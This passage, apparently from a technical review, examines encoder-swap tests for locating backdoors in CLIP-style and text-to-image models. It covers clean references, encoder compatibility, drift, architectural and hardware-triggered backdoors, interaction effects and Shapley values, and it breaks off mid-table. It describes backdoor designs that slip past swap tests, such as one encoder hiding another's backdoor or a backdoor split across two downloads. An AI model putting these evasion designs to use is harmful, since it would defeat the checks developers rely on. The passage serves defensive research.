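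The retrieval scores of 0.0001 are harder to interpret. Xiang and colleagues say that exposure weakens when a task bypasses the carrier, but image–text retrieval still uses the image encoder. It also uses the same similarity score as zero-shot classification, in which these backdoors work almost every time. The trigger's location probably explains the difference. If neither the query nor the ranked images contained the image trigger, any image-triggered backdoor would score near zero. The backdoor in *BadCLIP* (2023), an unrelated attack with the same name as Liang-BadCLIP, did work in image–text retrieval when the query images contained the trigger, yet the audit's retrieval score for that attack was 0.0010. So the low scores don't show that a search engine that accepts images from strangers is safe from these backdoors.

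A simpler rule would have done equally well on the four counted cases. Under this rule, image-triggered backdoors affect products that process images, and text-triggered backdoors affect products that process text queries. The rule needs no swap or clean reference. Unlike the audit, it would have wrongly predicted exposure to text queries for ToxicTextCLIP. This is the only audited case where the swap may have helped, but its reproduction was weak.

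In the BadTextTower control, the image encoder carries the backdoor, so a swap should classify it as visual, and the audit's rule would then predict exposure in products that use only image embeddings. But those products cannot receive a text trigger, and measured target success in them was 0.0031. The backdoor did affect text reranking, where the share of queries with the target ranked first rose by 0.215. A product's developer can use the carrier to decide which encoder to distrust, but to predict exposure they also need to know where the trigger can enter.

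The audit also covers only one architecture. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a newer attack that the audit doesn't include, achieved near-perfect success on five architectures and eleven datasets. Swapping encoders in those models would test whether the image encoder is still the only part that carries the backdoor when both the attack and the architecture change.

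## What must be true for a swapped model to count as evidence?

A backdoor may disappear after an encoder swap because the tester has removed the part that carried it, or because the hybrid's two encoders no longer work together. A backdoor can also survive every swap because it is in the supposedly clean reference too, or in the code that runs the model. The swap is good evidence only if the reference is clean, the encoders work together, nothing relevant changes except the backdoor, and the tester has accounted for every part of the system.

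### Choosing a clean reference

In practice, a clean reference is usually a model that someone has decided to trust. *CleanCLIP* (2023), which proposes a defence against CLIP backdoors, trained models on a copy of CC3M downloaded in January 2022. The paper acknowledges that poisoning such web-scale datasets is practical, but assumes that its copy was clean.

Public models may contain backdoors that nobody planted. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes a photograph of a birthday cake in CC3M that seems to have become a trigger by accident. The researchers used optimisation to recover one trigger pattern from their own CLIP model and another from a model that OpenCLIP released. The patterns succeeded 92.38% and 98.92% of the time when added to ImageNet photographs. These results don't prove that the cake photograph was responsible, because similar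 optimisation can find patterns that fool ordinary image models. They are still a reason not to assume that a well-known download is clean.

The reference only has to be free of the backdoor under test. The tester can check this with $a_{00}$, the target success with two clean encoders, which should be about 0.10 in the ten-class image readout. If $a_{00}$ and $a_{11}$ are both 0.99, the reference also responds to the trigger. The localization signal is then zero, and the decision rule calls it "weak" even though the backdoor works almost every time. The signal is also zero if both are 0.10, but in that case the backdoor isn't working. A report of a weak signal should therefore include both $a_{00}$ and $a_{11}$.

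The most convenient reference is the public base model from which the poisoned checkpoint started, which Xiang and colleagues used. However, the two models differ by everything the attacker's training changed. BadTextTower's text encoder was trained for ten epochs on CIFAR-10, so restoring the base encoder undoes both the backdoor and any other effects of that training.

A cleanly fine-tuned twin avoids most of this problem. The tester makes one by repeating the training from the same base model without the poison. An exact twin requires the attacker's data and training settings, which a victim rarely has, but an approximate one is still useful. Training several twins with different random seeds also shows how much target success varies without poison. A twin doesn't help if the base model was already compromised, because the twin inherits the same backdoor.

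The tester could avoid that risk by using a clean model that someone else trained from scratch, but its encoders are unlikely to be compatible with those of the poisoned checkpoint.

### Keeping the encoders compatible

Contrastive training compares a model's image embeddings only with its own text embeddings. As Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, point out, rotating both sets of embeddings together leaves every score unchanged. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, which means that $Q^\top Q = I$ (a rotation is one example). Then

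$$(Q f_V(x))^\top (Q f_T(t)) = f_V(x)^\top Q^\top Q f_T(t) = f_V(x)^\top f_T(t).$$

Two training runs can therefore produce models that behave identically but have embeddings that point in different directions. A hybrid takes one embedding from each model, so its score is $f_V(x)^\top Q f_T(t)$, and $Q$ no longer cancels.

Suppose model A uses two-dimensional embeddings and places dog photographs and the dog prompt at $(1,0)$, and cat photographs and the cat prompt at $(0,1)$. Model B is the same model with all its embeddings rotated 90° clockwise, so dog photographs and the dog prompt are at $(0,-1)$, and cat photographs and the cat prompt are at $(1,0)$. Both models classify every photograph correctly. If a tester combines A's image encoder with B's text encoder, a dog photograph scores 0 with the dog prompt and 1 with the cat prompt, and a cat photograph scores −1 with the dog prompt and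 0 with the cat prompt. The hybrid therefore labels everything "cat". If the backdoor's target were "dog", target success would be zero, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the swap had removed the backdoor.

With ten equal classes, this failure is easy to miss because target success is about 0.10 both for a broken hybrid that guesses at random and for a working hybrid that ignores the trigger. The tester should therefore also measure every hybrid's accuracy on clean images, which would be about 10% for the broken hybrid and should be close to the original models' accuracy for the working one.

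*un²CLIP* (2025), a study of how to improve CLIP's image encoder, includes a good example of this check. The researchers exchanged the encoders of two OpenAI models that take images of different sizes, 224 and 336 pixels wide, and measured zero-shot accuracy:

| Image encoder | Text encoder | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 | 224 | 75.5% | 95.6% |
| 224 | 336 | 75.4% | 95.5% |
| 336 | 336 | 76.6% | 94.9% |
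| 336 | 224 | 76.5% | 95.0% |

Across seven benchmarks, changing the text encoder never moved accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. These two models are clearly compatible, but that isn't evidence about models from unrelated training runs.

Xiang and colleagues report clean accuracies of about 0.97 to 0.98 for their poisoned image classifiers, but their swap tables list only target success. This omission doesn't affect the *BadEncoder* reproduction, in which the text encoder never changed, but it matters more for Liang-BadCLIP and ContrastivePoisoning. Replacing their poisoned image encoders with a clean one reduced target success to 0.0994, which a broken hybrid might also score. A broken hybrid is unlikely, because all the encoders started from the same weights and the opposite hybrids matched triggered images to the clean "airplane" prompt almost every time. Still, measuring clean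 accuracy would have shown whether the hybrids worked, and it required only one more pass over the test images.

Researchers study this kind of compatibility with "model stitching", which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and measures how well the combination performs. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to work by Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015. Researchers usually train a small stitching layer between the two halves to convert one model's representations into the other's, as the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) explains. An encoder swap resembles stitching without this layer.

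Training such a layer to connect an unrelated clean model can hide a mismatch between the parts it joins. Hernandez and colleagues found that stitched ResNets could reach high accuracy even when the joined layers came from distant depths in the two networks. They suspect that the stitching layer finds a representation that differs from the one the second network expects but happens to give similar answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) likewise found that stitching can produce representations that perform well despite being far outside the second network's normal range. In a backdoor test, a layer trained for accuracy might suppress the backdoor or introduce new errors, so the tester could no longer attribute the result to the encoder.

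An orthogonal map is a safer connection than a flexible layer because it preserves distances and angles, so it can't move triggered images relative to ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues found that, after subtracting the average embedding, a single orthogonal map approximately aligns independently trained models from the CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA families. A map fitted only on images also aligned the text embeddings. A tester could fit one on clean images before building the hybrids. These hybrids would need the accuracy check too, because the alignment is only approximate and the study covered ordinary images and text.

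The check should cover both hybrids. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues that two representations are functionally similar only if stitching works in both directions. Success in one direction shows that the first representation contains what the second needs for the task, but the reverse may not hold. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) warns that judging a stitched model only by its output performance can make two networks look more alike than they are. High clean accuracy is therefore necessary for a trustworthy hybrid, but it doesn't guarantee that the hybrid processes triggered inputs as the original model would.

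### Separating the backdoor from other changes

A poisoned encoder may also behave differently from a clean one when there is no trigger. Struppek and colleagues tried to prevent this by training their poisoned text encoder to match the clean encoder's embeddings on ordinary prompts, and its average performance on those prompts hardly changed. *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers* re-examined their attack using prompts related to the target. Such prompts are too rare in general test sets to affect the average much.

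The study measures the semantic drift of a prompt $x$ as

$$1 - \cos\big(f_{\text{clean}}(x), f_{\text{poisoned}}(x)\big),$$

which is zero if the embedding's direction hasn't changed. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the image generator produce black-and-white pictures. The researchers compared 120 trigger-free prompts that asked for black-and-white images with 120 that used neutral words such as "photo". The black-and-white prompts drifted 9.43 times as much on average. The ratio was 3.17 when the target was a blurry style and 1.50 when it was a dog.

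The drift also affected the pictures. The poisoned system could produce a colour image when asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat. A separate, clean CLIP model scored how well the pictures matched their prompts. Scores for the black-and-white prompts fell by as much as 0.10, or about a third, while scores for neutral prompts barely changed. For the dog target, related and unrelated prompts did not differ significantly ($p = 0.83$). The size of the side effect therefore depends on the target, so a tester can't assume it is negligible.

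Image encoders can drift as well. In one backdoored image encoder whose target was the lorikeet, a parrot, embeddings of other birds moved more than those of unrelated images. Before measuring the movement, the researchers used the unrelated images to align the clean and poisoned embeddings, because a difference in orientation would otherwise have looked like drift.

A transplant moves this drift into the clean model along with the backdoor. Suppose transplanting an encoder raises target success from 0.10 to 0.30, a signal of 0.20, well above the 0.05 cutoff. If the hybrid also labels 28% of the same images "airplane" without the trigger, the trigger adds only 0.02. The tester can detect this by scoring the same inputs with and without the trigger in all four combinations.

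Drift this large can't explain the audit's strong image-encoder results. Liang-BadCLIP had a clean accuracy of 0.9706, so it misclassified about 3% of ordinary photographs. Even if it had labelled all of those "airplane", along with the 10% that really show airplanes, only about 13% of ordinary photographs would have received that label, compared with 99.94% when the trigger was present.

Ordinary fine-tuning might change how an encoder responds to an odd patch or a strange word, and comparing inputs with and without the trigger doesn't rule this out. To test for this with a placebo swap, the tester fine-tunes a clean encoder in the same way as the poisoned one but without the poison, then puts it into the clean model. Target success should stay at the baseline. If it rises, the fine-tuning alone accounts for some of the effect.

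The same placebo encoder can replace the poisoned encoder in the suspect model. If this removes the backdoor as completely as restoring the original base encoder does, then the base encoder did not remove it by undoing the ordinary fine-tuning. The placebo is in effect the fine-tuned twin from earlier, used one encoder at a time.

In a similar comparison, the drift study fine-tuned a clean encoder on general image–caption pairs and found little change in how well pictures matched their prompts. But the test used general prompts, so it doesn't show whether harmless fine-tuning would also have disrupted the black-and-white prompts. A placebo is most informative when it is tested on exactly the same inputs as the poisoned encoder.

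### Parts outside the encoders

Xiang and colleagues used the same tokenizer, which splits text into units, and the same image preprocessing throughout their audit. That is reasonable if the attacker supplied only weights, as they assume for BadTextTower. If the attacker supplied a complete software package, these parts could be malicious too, and swapping encoders would leave them in place. The tester should replace them with trusted copies in a separate test.

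Normalization statistics are easy to overlook when swapping encoders. CLIP models with a ResNet image encoder use batch normalization, which keeps running averages of the network's activations. PyTorch stores these averages separately from the trainable weights, so code that copies only the trainable weights would leave the poisoned model's averages inside a supposedly clean encoder.

Larger systems often have a connector, a small network that translates an encoder's output for another model. *un²CLIP* notes that when developers train a connector together with the encoder, the connector may learn some of what they wanted the encoder to learn. It could presumably learn part of a backdoor too, so it needs to be swapped separately.

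The logit scale $\gamma$ doesn't need this test when the readout depends only on which answer ranks first, because it can't change the order. Some CLIP-like models also add the same constant to every score, which can't change the order either.

This argument assumes exact arithmetic. Computers round, and different graphics processors (GPUs) can add the same numbers in different orders, which changes the rounding. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives a calculation whose exact answer is 1. One Nvidia GPU returned about 0.99999994 and another about 0.99999905. Differences this small are usually harmless, but they can change the model's prediction when two classes are almost tied.

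Möller and colleagues altered image classifiers to give a chosen image different labels on two different GPUs. This worked in more than 90% of attempts for almost every pair of devices they tested, and the altered models kept a median of 99.8% of their original performance. The trigger is the hardware, not anything in the image.

To find where the difference arises, they adapted activation patching. They ran the image through the first $i$ layers on one GPU, copied the resulting activation to the other GPU and ran the remaining layers there. Repeating this for every $i$ shows how much each layer shifts the result from one label to the other. In two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and EfficientNetV2-S, small differences accumulated over many layers. In a vision transformer, the first layer sometimes dominated, but for some pairs of GPUs it made no measurable difference, yet the attack succeeded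 just as often.

An encoder swap would probably misdiagnose a backdoor like this in CLIP. On a GPU that doesn't activate the backdoor, all four combinations would look normal. On the right GPU, replacing either encoder would probably break the near-tie, so both encoders would appear necessary. Möller and colleagues didn't test CLIP, but they found that the backdoors were fragile, with at most 6% still working after a single step of fine-tuning on clean data. The tester should therefore first reproduce the fault on the original hardware, with the same numerical precision and batch size, and then run every hybrid under those conditions.

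A backdoor can also be part of the model's architecture, the sequence of operations that its code performs. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) tested image classifiers with three kinds of backdoor by resetting their weights and retraining them on a face-recognition dataset. This removed the two backdoors stored in weights but not the architectural one, whose trigger cut the new model's accuracy to about an eighth, the level of random guessing. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, says that no mainstream benchmark has detailed labels for such malicious structures, which makes it hard to measure whether a repair is complete.

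The branch swap is particularly poor at finding these backdoors because the clean reference, by definition, has the same architecture as the suspect model. If the tester loads clean weights into the attacker's code, the trigger still works, so all four combinations respond to it and the signal is close to zero. The tester can fix this by running the same clean weights in both the supplied code and a trusted implementation. If the trigger works only in the supplied code, that code carries the backdoor.

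### A checklist of controls

The first three controls below need no training, only extra passes over test inputs, so there is little reason to skip them. The placebo swap probably takes the most compute.

| Control | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| Measure target success in the clean reference | The reference contains the same backdoor |
| Measure clean accuracy for both mixed hybrids | The encoders don't fit together |
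| Score the same inputs without the trigger in all four combinations | Drift on ordinary inputs looks like a backdoor |
| Swap in an encoder fine-tuned the same way without poison | Ordinary fine-tuning causes the effect |
| Copy normalization statistics with their encoder, and test trusted copies of the tokenizer, preprocessing and connector | The backdoor is in a part that the swap left behind |
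| Run clean weights in both the supplied code and trusted code | The backdoor is in the architecture |
| Run every combination on the original hardware, with the original precision and batch size | The backdoor depends on the device |

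## What happens when the behaviour depends on two parts together?

An encoder swap gives a clear answer when one encoder carries the backdoor and the other makes no difference. But the effect of poisoning one encoder can depend on whether the other is poisoned too. The interaction measures this dependence, and the four scores from a branch swap are enough to calculate it:

$$I = a_{11} - a_{10} - a_{01} + a_{00}.$$

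As before, the left digit stands for the image encoder, the right digit for the text encoder, and 1 means poisoned. Regrouping the terms gives

$$I = (a_{11} - a_{01}) - (a_{10} - a_{00}).$$

Here $a_{11} - a_{01}$ is the drop in target success when the tester restores the image encoder in the poisoned model, and $a_{10} - a_{00}$ is the rise when the tester transplants the poisoned image encoder into the clean model. If $I$ is zero, the drop and the rise are equal. If $I$ is positive, the two poisoned encoders together raise target success by more than the sum of their separate effects, and if it is negative, by less.

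The interaction calculated from Xiang and colleagues' published scores is at most 0.0002, in either direction, for each of the five checkpoints in their branch-swap table. Their audit therefore doesn't show how well the branch swap works when the encoders do interact. Invented scores can still show what the published rule would do in that case.

### Four ways two encoders can combine

| Case | $a_{00}$ | $a_{10}$ | $a_{01}$ | $a_{11}$ | VRS | TRS | CSS | $I$ |
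|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Either enough | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Additive | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Text encoder hides the backdoor | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 80,000,000 | 0 | −80,000,000 | −0.80 |

When the backdoor needs both encoders, CSS is 1 and the rule gives the right verdict, "coupled".

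When either encoder alone can carry the backdoor, VRS and TRS tie, so the rule selects neither encoder. The large negative interaction still shows that the two effects overlap and that the tester should restore both encoders together. Restoring one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither carries the backdoor.

In the additive case, each poisoned encoder raises target success by 0.40, and together they raise it by 0.80. There is no interaction, yet CSS is 0.5. The reason is that dividing $I$ by the full effect gives

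$$\frac{I}{a_{11} - a_{00}} = 1 - \text{VRS} - \text{TRS},$$

whereas CSS is $1 - \max(\text{VRS}, \text{TRS})$. Subtracting one from the other leaves the smaller of the two ratios, so

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{I}{a_{11} - a_{00}} + \min(\text{VRS}, \text{TRS}).$$

CSS therefore measures interaction only if the weaker encoder has no effect by itself. If the two encoders' effects are additive, CSS equals the weaker encoder's own contribution, although Xiang and colleagues describe it as the residual effect that requires both components. Reporting $I$ alongside CSS would remove this ambiguity without further measurements.

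The hidden backdoor is the most dangerous of the four because the rule misses it. The clean and the fully poisoned model both score 0.10, so the signal is zero and the verdict is "weak". The enormous ratios in the table come from dividing by $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, and the rule reaches its verdict before using them. But the poisoned image encoder scores 0.90 with a clean text encoder. This could happen if the poisoned text encoder had moved the "airplane" embedding away from where the image encoder puts triggered images. A developer who took only the image encoder and paired it with a clean text encoder would get a working backdoor from a checkpoint that had passed the test. A classifier trained on the image embeddings might well be exposed too.

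None of the audited checkpoints behaved like this, but an attacker might want one that did. The tester can guard against this without further measurements, because computing the signal already requires measuring all four combinations. They should accept "weak" only if both hybrids and the fully poisoned model score close to the clean model.

### When scores add but answers don't

Target success counts how often the target wins, which can create an interaction that isn't there in CLIP's underlying scores. Let $u$ and $v$ be the clean model's embeddings of a triggered image and the target prompt, scaled to length 1, and let $u'$ and $v'$ be the poisoned model's. The cosine scores in the four combinations are $u^\top v$, $u'^\top v$, $u^\top v'$ and $u'^\top v'$, so their interaction is

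$$u'^\top v' - u'^\top v - u^\top v' + u^\top v = (u' - u)^\top (v' - v).$$

This is zero if either encoder leaves its embedding unchanged, or if the two changes are at right angles.

Suppose the interaction in the scores is zero. In the clean model, the target prompt scores 0.03 below its best rival on every triggered image. Each poisoned encoder raises the target's score by 0.02 and leaves the rival's unchanged. One poisoned encoder still leaves the target 0.01 behind, but two put it 0.01 ahead on every image. Target success is then 0 with no poisoned encoder, 0 with either one alone, and 1 with both, the same as if the encoders had been designed to work only as a pair.

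Restoring one encoder would stop this backdoor, but the target would trail its best rival by only 0.01, so a slightly stronger trigger might bring the backdoor back. Recording the average gap between the target and its best rival, along with target success, would show how close the hybrid still is to choosing the target.

### The learned prompt in Bai-BadCLIP

The audit's one coupled verdict was for Bai-BadCLIP, the attack that needs both a learned prompt and an image trigger (a faint pattern). Its target success in the four conditions was:

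| | Clean prompt | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger | 0.1019 | 0.1002 |
| Trigger | 0.0998 | 1.0000 |

The interaction is $1.0000 - 0.1002 - 0.0998 + 0.1019 = 0.9019$, which is practically the whole effect. Removing the trigger disables every backdoor, however many components carry it, so half of the table was predictable and the result is weaker evidence of "both needed" than it looks.

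*BadEncoder*, whose backdoor is in the image encoder alone, would produce the same pattern. In the audit, restoring that encoder lowered target success on triggered images by 0.90. Without the trigger, the poisoned model classified 97.64% of images correctly, so it labelled at most about 12% of them "airplane". A table of encoder against trigger would therefore show an interaction of roughly 0.90 and make *BadEncoder* look coupled.

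Bai-BadCLIP scores 0.0998 with the trigger and a clean prompt, so the trigger can't produce the target through ordinary prompts. The backdoor therefore depends on the learned prompt.

In the original attack, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) kept both of CLIP's encoders frozen. They trained only the trigger pattern and a small network called the context generator, which takes the image's embedding and produces part of the text prompt. Because the prompt depends on the image, a trigger in the image changes the embeddings from both frozen encoders.

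If the reproduction followed this design, the context generator is the only poisoned component in the model. Removing it stops the backdoor, as the score of 0.0998 shows. Adding it to a clean CLIP model recreates the poisoned model exactly, because the encoders were never poisoned. The generator is therefore necessary and sufficient for the backdoor. The "coupled" verdict is correct in the sense that the generator does nothing harmful without the trigger, but repairing the model only requires replacing the generator.

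Bai and colleagues separately tested whether the image and text embeddings work together inside the poisoned model. They gave the image encoder and the context generator the same picture, with or without the trigger, in all four combinations. The average similarity between the image and the target prompt was highest when both received the triggered version. They attribute the attack's success to the combined effect of the changes in the two embeddings.

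This comparison comes closer to testing for interaction because it separates two routes through the model instead of switching the trigger off altogether. Interaction requires the joint increase in similarity to exceed the sum of the separate increases. Finding the highest similarity with both triggers isn't enough, since the additive case also scores highest with both encoders poisoned. Even an increase above that sum would not show how often the model chooses the target class, because the generator also changes the prompts for all the other classes.

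Bai and colleagues also trained a version of the attack with a fixed prompt, so that the trigger could affect only the image embedding:

| Prompt | Attack success, classes used in training | Attack success, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 95.31% | 2.21% |
| Depends on the image | 99.52% | 99.02% |

These are averages over 11 datasets. A trigger that works through the image embedding alone can apparently produce almost all of the attack's effect on familiar classes, but it fails when the classes change. However, the fixed-prompt version had its own training run and trigger, so this isn't the same as restoring one part of the original model. It shows that an attacker doesn't need the text route on familiar classes, but the finished attack may still use it there.

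The audit also lists a target success of 1.0000 for Bai-BadCLIP on "downstream visual classification", which Xiang and colleagues define as a classifier trained on frozen image embeddings. They conclude that the backdoor is fully exposed when a product reuses CLIP's visual features. This result would be surprising if the image encoder is clean, because a new classifier trained on ordinary photographs would have no obvious reason to associate a faint pattern with airplanes.

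The 1.0000 may instead come from the attack's native test. To check that the reproduced attack worked, Xiang and colleagues measured "downstream classification" with the learned prompt and the trigger, and that score was also 1.0000. They don't say that the two scores are the same measurement, and they also use the label "downstream classification" for ContrastivePoisoning, which has no learned prompt. One could settle this by removing the context generator, training a classifier on the image embeddings and then adding the trigger. Without that test, the 1.0000 is weak evidence that Bai-BadCLIP's image encoder is dangerous by itself.

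### A backdoor split between two downloads

Image generators provide a better example of a backdoor that needs two poisoned components. People often build their own generator by downloading a text encoder from one place and a diffusion model, which draws the picture, from another. Jiang, He and colleagues (2024) split a backdoor between these two parts in *Combinational Backdoor Attack against Customized Text-to-Image Models*. The poisoned text encoder turns the trigger into an unusual embedding, and the poisoned diffusion model draws the target when it receives that embedding.

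In one experiment, the target was a particular cartoon. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the generated pictures using SSIM, a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical images. The SSIM was 0.9477 with both components poisoned, but 0.1105 with a clean text encoder and the poisoned diffusion model. When the target was a Van Gogh style, the attack succeeded about 94% of the time with both components poisoned.

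Restoring the text encoder therefore removes the backdoor. For the opposite hybrid, with a poisoned text encoder and a clean diffusion model, Jiang and colleagues show sample pictures in which the backdoor stays dormant. They give no similarity score for this hybrid or for the fully clean generator, so two of the four numbers in the formula are missing. If the poisoned text encoder makes no difference when the diffusion model is clean, those two numbers are equal and cancel, and the interaction is $0.9477 - 0.1105$, or about 0.84.

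Testing each downloaded component with a trusted counterpart does not reveal a backdoor like this, because the target output appears only when the two downloaded components are used together. The test has to include the combination that the developer intends to use.

The tester also needs replacement parts from an independent source. Jiang and colleagues tried the attack on three text encoders and three diffusion models, and all nine pairings produced the target cartoon, with similarities between 0.93 and 0.96. If a tester replaced a poisoned text encoder with a supposedly clean one from the same attacker, the backdoor could survive, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the text encoder was not involved.

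### Three text encoders in one generator

Parts can also depend on each other without anyone designing them to. Stable Diffusion 3 uses three text encoders at once. Two of them, CLIP-L and CLIP-G, come from CLIP models, and the third, T5-XXL, comes from a much larger language model. Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Just Enough*, poisoned each encoder independently and then tested all seven combinations with at least one poisoned encoder. They looked for the smallest set that worked as well as poisoning all three:

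| Attacker's goal | Smallest matching set | Success with that set | Success with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one object | CLIP-G | 100% | 100% |
| Change the style | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 99.6% | 100% |
| Change an action | CLIP-L and CLIP-G | 76% | 76% |
| Replace the whole scene | All three | 97.8% | 97.8% |

The model, the training method and the kind of trigger stayed the same, but the encoder that carried the backdoor changed with the target. Tracing an object-swapping backdoor to CLIP-G therefore doesn't show that CLIP-G would carry a backdoor with a different target, even in the same generator. T5-XXL has about 85% of the text encoders' parameters, yet the attacker didn't need to modify it for three of the four targets.

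"Smallest matching set" is a stricter standard than "smallest set that works". For replacing the whole scene, the two CLIP encoders reached 70% without T5-XXL, so restoring only T5-XXL would weaken that backdoor but leave it working most of the time.

The smallest set of encoders an attacker needs to poison can differ from the smallest set a defender needs to restore, so the table doesn't show which encoders to restore. Poisoning CLIP-G alone is enough to replace an object, but restoring it removes the backdoor only if CLIP-L and T5-XXL can't produce the same behaviour together. To find out, the tester has to check the combination in which those two are poisoned and CLIP-G is clean.

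The percentages are averages over several targets, scored by automatic judges. Chen and colleagues used image classifiers for objects and styles, and a model that answers questions about pictures for scenes and actions. For scenes and styles they tested 50 captions per target, so each caption counts for two percentage points of that target's result. The difference between 99.6% and 100% is negligible, but the one between 70% and 97.8% is too large to dismiss.

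### Repairs that make the output worse

Nushi and colleagues ran into the same difficulties in 2016 while studying ordinary errors rather than backdoors. Their image-captioning system had three components in sequence. A visual detector listed words that fitted the image. A language model, which had no access to the image, turned those words into 500 likely captions. A reranker then chose the caption that best matched the image.

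To simulate a repair, crowdworkers corrected one component's output, and the rest of the system ran on the corrected version. Workers then judged the final captions for 1,000 images:

| Components repaired | Satisfactory captions | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 18% |
| Language model | 59.3% | 3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 27% |
| All three | 86.9% | 50% |

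The system's designers had expected the visual detector to matter more than the reranker. Repairing the three components separately gained 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points, a total of 27.5. Repairing all three together gained 29.1 points. The extra 1.6 points are probably within sampling error, so the overall gains look almost additive.

The components may still have interacted. The extra gain from repairing all three together is the sum of three pairwise interactions and one three-way interaction, and positive and negative interactions can cancel. Separating them would require repairing the components in pairs, but Nushi and colleagues report only single repairs and the repair of all three.

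Other results show that the components depended on each other. The reranker could only choose from the captions it received, and for 19.2% of images, most workers found no good caption among its top ten. Repairing the reranker alone could therefore satisfy people on at most about 80.8% of images. Repairing all three components reached 86.9%, presumably because repairing the other two gave the reranker better captions to choose from.

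Some repairs made the captions worse. When the workers corrected only the visual detector's objects, the share of satisfactory captions rose from 57.8% to 69.1%, but when they corrected only its activities, the share fell to 57.1%. Correcting both gave 68.0%, less than correcting the objects alone. These drops are only about ten images in 1,000, but individual cases show how they can happen. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. When workers removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse, because the language model treated a teddy bear in glasses as unlikely and produced a caption about a person.

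An upstream error can thus compensate for a weakness downstream, much as the poisoned text encoder in the invented example hides the backdoor in the image encoder. A component may be faulty even if restoring it has no effect or makes matters worse. Nushi and colleagues also note that when two consecutive components are faulty, repairing only one may not improve the output, while repairing both improves it greatly, which for a backdoor is the "either enough" case.

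### Testing many parts

With $n$ parts, each either clean or poisoned, there are $2^n$ combinations. Chen and colleagues could test all 8 combinations of three encoders. Twelve parts give 4,096 combinations, and 24 give about 16.8 million. If each measurement took ten seconds, testing every combination would take about 11 hours for twelve parts and more than five years for 24. Human repairs cost more. Nushi and colleagues put the cost of testing a single combination, with all three components repaired for 1,000 images, at up to $1,850.

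Testing only single parts and pairs takes far fewer tests than testing every combination. A model with 24 parts needs 24 single transplants and 276 paired ones. But transplanting pairs misses a backdoor that needs three poisoned parts, and restoring pairs misses one that any one of three parts can produce alone.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, summarise all the combinations in one number per part. Imagine poisoning the parts of a clean model one after another, in random order, and recording how much target success changes at each step. A part's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

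$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[a(S \cup \{i\}) - a(S)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all parts, and $a(S)$ is target success when exactly the parts in $S$ are poisoned. The values always add up to the difference between the fully poisoned and the fully clean model. With two encoders, the image encoder's value is the average of its transplanting and restoring effects:

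$$\phi_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(a_{10} - a_{00}) + (a_{11} - a_{01})\big].$$

For the hidden backdoor, this gives 0.40 for the image encoder and −0.40 for the text encoder. The signal is zero because the two values cancel, but the problem is visible when they are viewed separately.

Shapley values are less helpful for choosing a repair. Each encoder has a value of 0.45 whether the backdoor needs both encoders or either one is enough. Yet restoring one encoder removes the backdoor completely in the first case and does nothing in the second. The Shapley value averages the effects of transplanting and restoring an encoder, which hides the difference between them. The interaction measures that difference.

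Exact Shapley values need all $2^n$ measurements, but a random sample of orders gives an estimate. With 24 parts, 200 random orders take about 4,600 measurements, or 13 hours at ten seconds each. The standard error of each value is then at most about 0.07, which is small enough to find a dominant part but not to rank several weak ones.

Searching over sets of parts answers the more practical question of which parts are enough to produce the backdoor. Chen and colleagues propose ranking the sets by number of trainable parameters and testing them from smallest to largest. This order suits their question about how little an attacker has to train, but in the worst case the search still tests every set.

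A faster search starts from the fully poisoned model and restores one part at a time. The tester leaves each part clean if the backdoor survives and puts the poisoned version back if it doesn't. After $n$ measurements, the parts still poisoned together produce the backdoor, and restoring any one of them would stop it in that hybrid. This guarantee holds only if poisoning an extra part never weakens the backdoor.

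The search finds one such set, but there may be others. Suppose either poisoned encoder is enough to produce the backdoor. If the tester restores the image encoder first, the backdoor still works, so the search identifies only the text encoder. If the tester starts with the text encoder, the search identifies only the image encoder. The tester should therefore go back to the original poisoned model, restore every part in the set that the search found, and measure target success again. If the backdoor still works, the remaining parts contain another set that can produce it, and the search has to start again from there. This procedure would miss a backdoor that another poisoned part hides, because the backdoor wouldn't show in the fully poisoned model, where the search begins.

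## What can be said when the effect is tiny?

When Xiang and colleagues swapped the encoders of ToxicTextCLIP, the caption-poisoning attack that they could reproduce only weakly, target success stayed close to zero in all four combinations:

| | Clean text encoder | Poisoned text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image encoder | $a_{00} = 0.0013$ | $a_{01} = 0.0011$ |
| Poisoned image encoder | $a_{10} = 0.0011$ | $a_{11} = 0.0009$ |

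The poisoned model produced the target slightly less often than the clean one. The localization signal is $|0.0009 - 0.0013| = 0.0004$, and

$$\text{VRS} = \frac{0.0011 - 0.0013}{0.0009 - 0.0013} = \frac{-0.0002}{-0.0004} = 0.5.$$

TRS and CSS are also 0.5. Someone who saw only the ratios might think that each encoder carries half of a backdoor. But changing a single score by 0.0002 is enough to change the picture completely:

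| Change to the scores | VRS | TRS | CSS | Verdict if there were no 0.05 cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
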